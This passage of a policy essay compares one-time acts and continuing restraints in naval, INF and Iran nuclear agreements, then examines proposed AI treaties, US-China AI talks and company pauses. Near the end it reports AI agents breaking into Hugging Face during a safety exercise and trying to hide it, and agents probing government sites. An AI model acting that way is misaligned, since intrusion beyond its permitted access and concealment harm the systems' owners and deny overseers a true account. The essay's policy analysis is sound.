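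The scrapped ships were gone, and replacing them was slow. Japan had started designing the battleship *Yamato* before it gave notice, but began building it only in November 1937. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice, and was the first Japanese battleship to break the old limits. Until then, Japan's battle fleet consisted of the ten ships the treaty had let it keep.

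Under the 1930 treaty, Japan disarmed one of those ten, the battleship *Hiei*, instead of scrapping her, which would have been a stronger act. It removed a gun turret, armour and some of the boilers, and used her for training. When the limits lapsed, Japan rebuilt her, and she was a battleship again by early 1940, nearly two years before *Yamato* was ready.

### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's one-time act was larger and much better supervised. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. They cut up, crushed, burned or blew up missiles, and the Soviet Union disposed of dozens by firing them.

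The treaty's continuing restraint, the ban on making, testing or owning such missiles, did not cover missiles of the same range launched from ships or aircraft.

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for another five, up to 185 in total. Up to 30 American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna, Utah. The Americans chose Votkinsk because it had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the treaty banned. The factory still made a longer-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The American inspectors measured vehicles leaving the plant, used an imaging machine to look inside the missile canisters, and could have a canister opened up to eight times a year.

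All of these inspections ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban continued. According to American officials, Russia later broke it with the 9M729 cruise missile. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. By early 2017, American officials were saying Russia had deployed the missile.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had concealed the range of its 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed a party to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, as though it were such a missile, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each set of tests looked lawful on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia has always denied this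 and says the missile can fly only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

Although the breach followed the end of inspections, inspectors with the same rights would probably not have seen the 9M729 being made. Apart from Votkinsk and Magna, the inspections had never covered missile factories, and a different company in Yekaterinburg developed the missile. Russia also had a growing reason to cheat, since China and other countries near its borders were free to build such missiles. Russian officials had complained about this for years, and in 2007 Vladimir Putin proposed opening the treaty to other countries.

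Satellites and other intelligence eventually exposed the missile, so the larger failure was in enforcement. In the five years between the public accusation and the American withdrawal on 2 August 2019, neither talks nor sanctions persuaded Russia to give up the missile. Donald Trump also cited China's missiles as a reason to leave.

None of the destroyed missiles was rebuilt, but this mattered less than it had for battleships, because the treaty had removed one way of launching missiles while leaving the technology in use at sea. Sixteen days after withdrawing, the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile, long used on ships, from a launcher on land to a range the treaty had banned. In November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new ballistic missile in the formerly banned range, and in August 2025 it dropped a self-imposed moratorium on deploying such weapons.

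### The Iran nuclear deal

In the Iran deal, the two sides exchanged different things, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed the same type of weapon on the same schedule. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States promised relief from sanctions. They agreed the terms in July 2015, but Iran had to complete several acts before the relief began in January 2016.

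| Iran's duty | Kind | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Ship out about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | Act | It never came back, but Iran made a new stock |
| Move about 13,000 centrifuges into sealed storage | Act | Iran put some of them back into use |
| Remove the core of the Arak reactor and fill it with concrete | Act | Iran never restored it |
| Keep no more than 300 kg of uranium compound, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, for 15 years | Restraint | Iran exceeded both limits in July 2019 |
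| Enrich no uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years | Restraint | Iran resumed in November 2019 |
| Enrich with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years | Restraint | Iran renounced the limit in January 2020 |

The Arak reactor mattered because its spent fuel would have contained plutonium. The deal let Iran build a redesigned reactor at the site that would produce much less plutonium.

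The IAEA's inspectors had cameras and seals at Iran's enrichment plants and could visit them daily. They could also monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25. This monitoring was meant to make it hard for Iran to equip a secret plant. If inspectors wanted to see an undeclared site and Iran objected, a dispute procedure had to settle the matter within 24 days.

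#### From the American exit to the strikes

The first major commitment to fail in the Iran nuclear deal was a continuing restraint, the US promise not to reimpose sanctions. In May 2018 the United States left the deal and brought its sanctions back, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Trump had campaigned against the deal, partly because its limits on Iran's nuclear program had end dates.

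Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried, without much success, to protect its trade. From May 2019 it abandoned its commitments in stages, usually about two months apart, and described each step as reversible. It argued that the deal entitled it to stop complying if the other side stopped. The early steps were small: Iran slightly exceeded the limit on its uranium stock, then enriched to 4.5 per cent. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, after sabotage at its Natanz plant. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

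Verification began to fail before the strikes. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) dates the main loss to February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the agreement that gave inspectors wider access. Inspectors have not been able to check the workshops that make centrifuges since then. They could still visit the declared enrichment plants, so they knew a good deal about Iran's uranium but less and less about its capacity to enrich it elsewhere.

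Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg at 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 per cent material. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*, the 60 per cent material was enough, in theory, for about ten bombs.

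#### Breakout times

For Iran, breakout time usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would take longer, perhaps many months. The US government estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and about a year while it was in force.

A rough calculation shows where the extra months came from. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making enough uranium for one bomb, about 28 kg enriched to 90 per cent, takes about 5,400 units if a state starts from natural uranium, but only about 1,460 if it has plenty of uranium already enriched to 3.67 per cent. The 300 kg of uranium compound that the deal allowed Iran held about a quarter of the low-enriched uranium needed to start from that level, so a bomb's worth would have taken about 4,400 units under the deal. A first-generation centrifuge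 does roughly 0.9 units a year, and Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running before the deal.

| | Stock kept in Iran | Stock shipped out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 centrifuges running | 1.9 months | 5.9 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges running | 3.8 months | 11.6 months |

Shipping out the uranium roughly tripled the breakout time, and running fewer centrifuges roughly doubled it. This calculation ignores the time needed to adjust the centrifuges and the chance that Iran would reconnect those in storage, but its results are close to the official estimates.

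The one-time shipment gave Iran's rivals extra warning, and the deal's continuing limit on the stock of low-enriched uranium preserved that warning. Without the limit, the 5,060 centrifuges could have replaced enough of the uranium for one bomb in about eight months.

The change after 2019 was so large because enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. One bomb then requires only about 60 more units of enrichment work, which even the 5,060 centrifuges could have done in five days. By June 2025 Iran had more and better centrifuges. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025), from an American institute that advocates a hard line on Iran, estimates that Iran could have converted its whole stock of 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade in less than a month.

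| Period | Time to a first bomb's worth of uranium |
|---|---|
| 2015, before the limits took effect | Two to three months |
| 2016 to 2018 | About a year |
| February 2023 | About 12 days, according to a senior Pentagon official |
| Early June 2025 | A few days |
| Late 2026 | Unknown |

Nobody can estimate Iran's breakout time for late 2026 because inspectors have lost track of the uranium and the centrifuges. Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped because of the damage to Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If that is true and Iran has no hidden centrifuges, it can't break out until it builds some. But a secret plant with a tenth of the centrifuges the deal allowed would need about seven weeks to turn recovered 60 per cent uranium into enough material for a bomb.

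#### The return of UN sanctions

The deal's sanctions mechanism, often called *snapback*, reversed the usual effect of a veto in the UN Security Council. It worked as follows.

1. A participant in the deal complained to the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments.
2. The Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution that would keep the old UN sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopted none, the sanctions returned automatically.

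Any permanent member could veto the second-step resolution to keep sanctions lifted, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, but most Council members said it had given up that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire, and the sanctions returned a month later.

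Snapback worked as designed, but it did not protect Iran when the United States left the deal in 2018. By the time the three European governments used it, Iran had already lost most of the sanctions relief that snapback could take away.

The restored UN resolutions are stricter than the deal. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment and let the IAEA verify the suspension (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*). Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the resolutions are legally binding. In September 2025, Iran agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but it cancelled the agreement that November after the IAEA's governing board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. As a result, nobody can check whether Iran has suspended enrichment.

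#### Removing the uranium or banning enrichment

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. In talks since then, the American and Iranian governments have argued over what to do with the highly enriched uranium, which would be a one-time act, and how long Iran must stop enriching, which would be a continuing restraint.

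In Islamabad in April, the Americans asked Iran to suspend uranium enrichment for 20 years, and Iran offered five, according to press reports collected in CNA's *US seeking 20-year pause of Iran uranium enrichment*. The Americans also wanted all the highly enriched uranium removed from the country. Iran would agree only to dilute it under supervision, according to Axios reporting cited in Dawn's *US proposed 20-year moratorium on uranium enrichment to Iran during Islamabad Talks*.

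The presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June, and Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) reproduces the text. At a minimum, the uranium was to be diluted inside Iran under IAEA supervision. The memorandum left enrichment to a final deal, due within 60 days. Iran had acted first in 2015, but this time the United States had to begin lifting its naval blockade, allow oil sales and start releasing frozen funds before talks on the nuclear terms could start.

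The ceasefire broke down two weeks later over attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Trump had by then suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension, while Iran still wanted a shorter one. Trump also still seemed to want the uranium shipped abroad after it was diluted.

Later proposals tried other combinations. Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days* relays a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya on an October draft. The draft would have moved the uranium to a third country or diluted it, with an independent check before each phase, and named China as a possible guarantor. In November, according to Weiss (2026) in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, the same channel cited unnamed sources as saying that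 Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich to 3.67 per cent on its own soil if it diluted the 60 per cent stock. This would have restored one of the 2015 limits. On the day Weiss's article appeared, Iran's foreign ministry ruled out sending the uranium abroad, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran’s agenda* (2026).

On 21 November, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the stockpile. Iran's parliamentary speaker said Iran would not negotiate until the United States met seven conditions. Asianet Newsable's *Araghchi Stresses Iran Two-Day Proposal Still on the Table for US* lists an end to the blockade and a formal declaration that the war is over among Iran's demands. By 1 December, the deadlock had lasted months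 and the strait was the main obstacle, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

Whether the uranium leaves Iran affects breakout time less than the argument suggests. Diluting the 60 per cent uranium to 3.67 per cent would increase the work needed for one bomb about twentyfold. Shipping out everything enriched to 20 per cent or more would have a similar effect, because Iran could start from the uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent, of which it had about six tonnes before the strikes, if it survived. With 5,060 centrifuges, Iran would need three or four months either way. Only a limit on centrifuges, or removing the low-enriched uranium as well, would extend the time much further. Removal would also stop Iran from seizing the material back and leave it with less for further bombs.

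Either act would also leave inspectors unsure whether Iran had declared all its material. Suppose Iran presented 400 kg of its 441 kg of 60 per cent uranium. The other 41 kg, roughly one bomb's worth, might lie under rubble or in a secret store, and inspectors could not tell which from the old records alone. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where it had stored much of this material. In November the IAEA said it still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared in Isfahan in June 2025, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

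Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens its nuclear sites. Its position follows the logic of the commitment problem, since the uranium is one of the few things it has left to trade, the United States abandoned the last deal, and other governments have taken Libya as a warning. The American position also has a basis, because a promise not to enrich for 20 years is worth little without inspectors, and Iran has kept them away from its enrichment plants since June 2025.

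### What the three cases can show

In all three treaties, a restraint failed before anyone reversed the main act. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a party has years to break a promise to refrain but only a short time to default on an act. The comparison also leaves out agreements in which a party never carried out its act, such as the plutonium agreement. All three treaties have ended, so they provide little evidence about what makes an agreement last.

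A sceptic could add that such agreements end for political reasons, whatever their form, and this is hard to dispute for the three agreements here. Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations before it renounced the naval limits. The INF Treaty ended after relations between Russia and the West had collapsed over Ukraine. The United States left the Iran deal because a new president disliked it, and no inspection could have prevented that.

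The form of an agreement may still affect how quickly the forbidden capability returns, but the Japanese and American cases do not isolate that effect because they involved different technologies. Japan needed seven years after its notice to put a new type of battleship into service, while the United States needed 16 days to test a missile with a banned range. Battleships are slow to build under any treaty, and the Americans already had the Tomahawk.

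The three acts in the Iran deal allow a fairer comparison, because the same government carried them out at about the same time and later had the same reasons to reverse them. Iran could reconnect the stored centrifuges at any time, and it did reconnect some. It had to enrich more uranium to replace what it had shipped to Russia, and within about three years of its first breach it had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for a bomb. It never restored the concrete-filled reactor core, even though the head of its atomic energy organisation claimed in 2019 that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for it. Iran may simply have wanted the reactor less than the centrifuges, which would also explain why it agreed to fill the core with concrete but insisted on keeping the centrifuges in storage. That would fit the irreversibility paradox, in which states most readily accept permanent acts that they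 least expect to need to undo.

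## Acts and restraints in proposed AI agreements

The most detailed proposal for an AI agreement also mixes acts with restraints, but relies more on restraints than those three treaties did. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States published it in November 2025. They believe AI companies are not on track to make artificial superintelligence safe before building it, and they want to halt its development until someone solves that problem, which could take decades. Their draft has fifteen articles, and they describe its numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

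| Subject | One-time act | Continuing restraint |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | None | Do no training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and get approval for each run above 10²² |
| Existing chips | Register large clusters and bring them into monitored sites within 120 days | Keep them there, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any move |
| New chips | Halt production at factories that inspectors cannot monitor | Send new chips only to monitored sites |
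| Chips whose use inspectors cannot check | Switch them off | Keep them off and let inspectors confirm it |
| Research | Set up a national agency to oversee researchers | Do no prohibited research |
| Withdrawal | Hand over or disable chip clusters before leaving | Stay out of dangerous AI development or risk attack |

### What the draft requires

The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it could limit how much people improve them.

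Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

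In the largest one-time act, each country must find every existing cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work, and large data centres can stay where they are. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner can't write chips off as scrap and repair them elsewhere.

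The draft's appendix sets registration dates by size.

| Chips in the cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume that each chip works about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples. The dates roughly match the time each cluster would need to finish a forbidden run, except for the largest, which could finish one on the first morning. The date for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120 days given in the main text.

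Registering and moving chips adds little to breakout time. If a country expelled its inspectors and used a million H100s in one run, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it could reach 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, in about 12 days. Switching chips off gives no more protection unless inspectors keep confirming that they are off.

The draft also allows a cap on each year's chip production, so that no country can stockpile chips and then withdraw.

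The research ban covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers work on better AI chips and on training methods that would let a developer avoid monitored sites. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains legal. Without this ban, more efficient methods would weaken the training limit every year.

### Who can change the limits

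The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each could veto any decision. The head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, but it makes tightening them equally hard. If the two governments disagreed, the threshold would stay the same, however much training methods had improved.

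*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but settles disagreements by vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on its 15-member council, and the other ten members are elected from other countries. Ten members make a quorum and a simple majority decides, so six votes could tighten the limit over American and Chinese objections. That would make it easier to keep the limit up to date, but neither country seems likely to give six others so much power over its AI industry.

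The two drafts also treat declared training runs differently. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a developer may go ahead with a run if the treaty's agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. The agency keeps what it learns about lawful runs to itself. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires explicit approval and gives the American and Chinese governments everything the technical body receives. This gives those two governments more assurance but exposes more of other countries' secrets to them.

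### Penalties and withdrawal

Under the Scher draft, either of the two powers could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft allows up to 20 *challenge inspections* (visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice) a year in each country, but each one needs the council's unanimous consent. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates for the veto by letting both powers do their own verification with satellites and spies, and by requiring countries to offer whistleblowers asylum.

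A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. A finding against the United States or China would apparently need that country's own vote.

The draft therefore includes a penalty that needs no vote. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions" alone, including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the member must try milder measures first. It must state publicly what would make it stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate.

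That promise may be the weakest restraint in the draft, since a nuclear-armed state would have to keep it just after being bombed by a rival. Scher and colleagues reply that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, and that states would act in self-defence whatever the terms of an agreement.

The withdrawal clause is much stricter than usual. A departing country must give 12 months' notice and, within that period, hand over its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The restraint therefore ends with a one-time act, so a country cannot leave lawfully and start training the next day. But a government that leaves to build superintelligence would have a strong reason not to comply, and the other countries would then have to use force or accept its decision.

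Scher and colleagues mention ways to prepare for a country leaving the agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or they could keep important data centres in third countries. With a working switch, a shutdown would require less cooperation from the departing country, but a rival could also use the switch to shut down a country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute.

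### Introducing the agreement in stages

An appendix to the Scher draft describes one way to reach the full agreement.

1. The United States and China make joint declarations, including a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They also begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on powerful systems every year and notify each other before large training runs.
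3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. They put the agreement into effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and the distribution of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence under joint safeguards.

The early stages consist mostly of disclosure, which demands little of each side and gives it some experience of the other's honesty. The more burdensome restraints come later. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation, and they also argue that waiting lets more chips spread and makes secret facilities more likely.

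### Other combinations of acts and restraints

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan from people associated with the campaign group ControlAI, relies mainly on restraints. It would ban superintelligence for 20 years to give governments time to build institutions that can manage it. Countries would start with national rules, including licences for large training runs and bans on AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from the computers they run on. They would then set up an international body and a shared laboratory that could do research forbidden elsewhere.

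The shared laboratory would give countries something in return for their restraint, and it might reduce the fear that a rival will use the pause to get ahead. It would also concentrate dangerous knowledge in one place, and the host country might be able to seize the laboratory's work if the agreement collapsed.

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China only declare and monitor large training runs, with no cap. A developer would have less reason to hide a run, since declaring it would not stop it. The two governments would also have fewer numbers to negotiate. But both could keep racing, with better information about the other's pace. Such an agreement helps only if a government that receives a worrying declaration can do something about it.

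The Scher draft includes this arrangement as its second stage, where declaration is preparation for a ban. But governments that want to keep developing AI could accept declaration without the ban.

### The case against a ban, and the replies

Some sceptics, including the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argue that formal limits bind only the honest side. The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence for this view. Scher and colleagues share this distrust and expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft agreement requires inspections and intelligence gathering as well as declarations.

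The strength of the objection depends on which duty a government wants to evade. A government would find it very hard to hide 100,000 chips, but it might hide a research project that needed only a few people and ordinary computers.

#### Can anyone police research?

Scher and colleagues reply that relatively few people can advance the most capable AI systems. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and think the essential group may number in the hundreds. Under the draft, governments would interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They could also offer researchers other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

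A ban would probably slow research considerably even if it were hard to enforce, because most researchers want legal jobs and publish their work. But a small group can make a large difference. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual threefold yearly gain.

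The list of approved training methods provides a second check. If a declared run above 10²² FLOP uses a secret method, inspectors may recognise it as evidence of forbidden research, but they would learn nothing from a run on hidden chips. Scher and colleagues accept that a handful of people working on a different approach to AI might escape notice.

The ban also raises legal problems. In the United States, a 1946 law made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government brought a case against a magazine that planned to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule, so it remains unsettled whether the Constitution allows such secrecy.

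#### Why now, and for how long?

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until AI systems are clearly dangerous, as some critics would, because nobody knows which training run will produce the first dangerous system. Once that system exists, an agreement must control how people use it as well as how they train its successors, and monitoring use is much more intrusive than monitoring training.

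The draft focuses on training partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. Models have improved a great deal since then, so governments negotiating now might have to restrict some uses of existing models from the start.

Others would accept a pause of a few years, perhaps while AI systems help solve the safety problem. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, and they doubt that early systems could help reliably or that people could trust the results. They prefer a halt with no end date, which leaders could lift early. However, Fearon's argument about bargaining implies that an open-ended halt would make the terms harder to agree on.

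#### Too much power for governments

An agreement that tracks researchers and puts computing under state supervision could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues concede this but think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency rules as safeguards.

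This reply is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Readers who doubt that would see new surveillance powers introduced to prevent something that may not happen. The draft also gives the final say to two governments whose main check on each other is a veto.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By December 2026 no government had adopted any of these proposals. The closest any came was during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, when the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

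The two governments' statements used different names for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments expected the next round by the end of November.

Setting up the US–China alert channel for superintelligence incidents is a one-time act, but the channel will be useful only if both governments keep reporting incidents, including embarrassing ones. Neither government had explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would run it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. On 12 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* still described the channel as a proposal.

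Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to the other country. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into computers in either country. Such a break-in had already happened within the United States in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done.

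Neither country accepted any limit on AI development. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave this lead as his reason for not sharing technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the VOA report that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

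#### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he saw no conflict between this agreement and competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

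No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account was also more general. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The words quoted from Xinhua did not mention military decisions.

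The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI is a continuing restraint with no announced verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither has defined what counts as a major military operation or said how much a person must do to be considered involved.

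Even a precise text would be extremely hard to verify. An inspector would need to see how orders move through a rival's command system, which militaries are very reluctant to reveal. Watching the system might not show whether a human is making the decisions, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is technically involved but may not be deciding anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions belong to humans.

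The promise may be easy to keep for now, because both governments have their own reasons to avoid losing control of their forces. The temptation to break it would grow if faster decisions began to win battles, and each side would then have to rely on intelligence reports alone to judge whether the other was still complying.

### Company pledges and pauses

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. A company can appoint an auditor in one day, but the auditor's value depends on what the company lets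 it see afterwards.

OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

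These pauses show that a leading company can stop quickly without a treaty. But OpenAI chose what to stop and will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. It keeps its chips, staff and model weights, so it could resume almost immediately.

Anthropic's experience shows how competitors can weaken such a promise. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped the unconditional pledge. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A plausible reason for the change is that if a company stops while its rivals continue, it loses money and influence, and the dangerous systems may arrive almost as soon.

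If every company adopted the same condition, however, only a company with a clear lead would have to pause. In a close race, when pressure to cut corners is greatest, no company would have to. Each company would also judge the size of its own lead, probably without reliable information about its rivals' unreleased models.

A national pause has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Trump has claimed a lead of at least a year, which would allow a longer pause, but he used that lead as a reason to keep going.

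In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would too, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators with enough access could tell whether a company had paused and report quickly if it started again. They would be more useful if they could publish their findings without the company's approval and the company could not easily dismiss them.

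If evaluators checked its rivals, a company could agree to pause for as long as they did, because it would no longer have to guess whether they had paused. The evaluators could not force it to stay paused. This arrangement would work only among companies that admit evaluators whom the others trust. To include Chinese developers, the two governments would probably have to agree on who the evaluators were and what they could report across the border.
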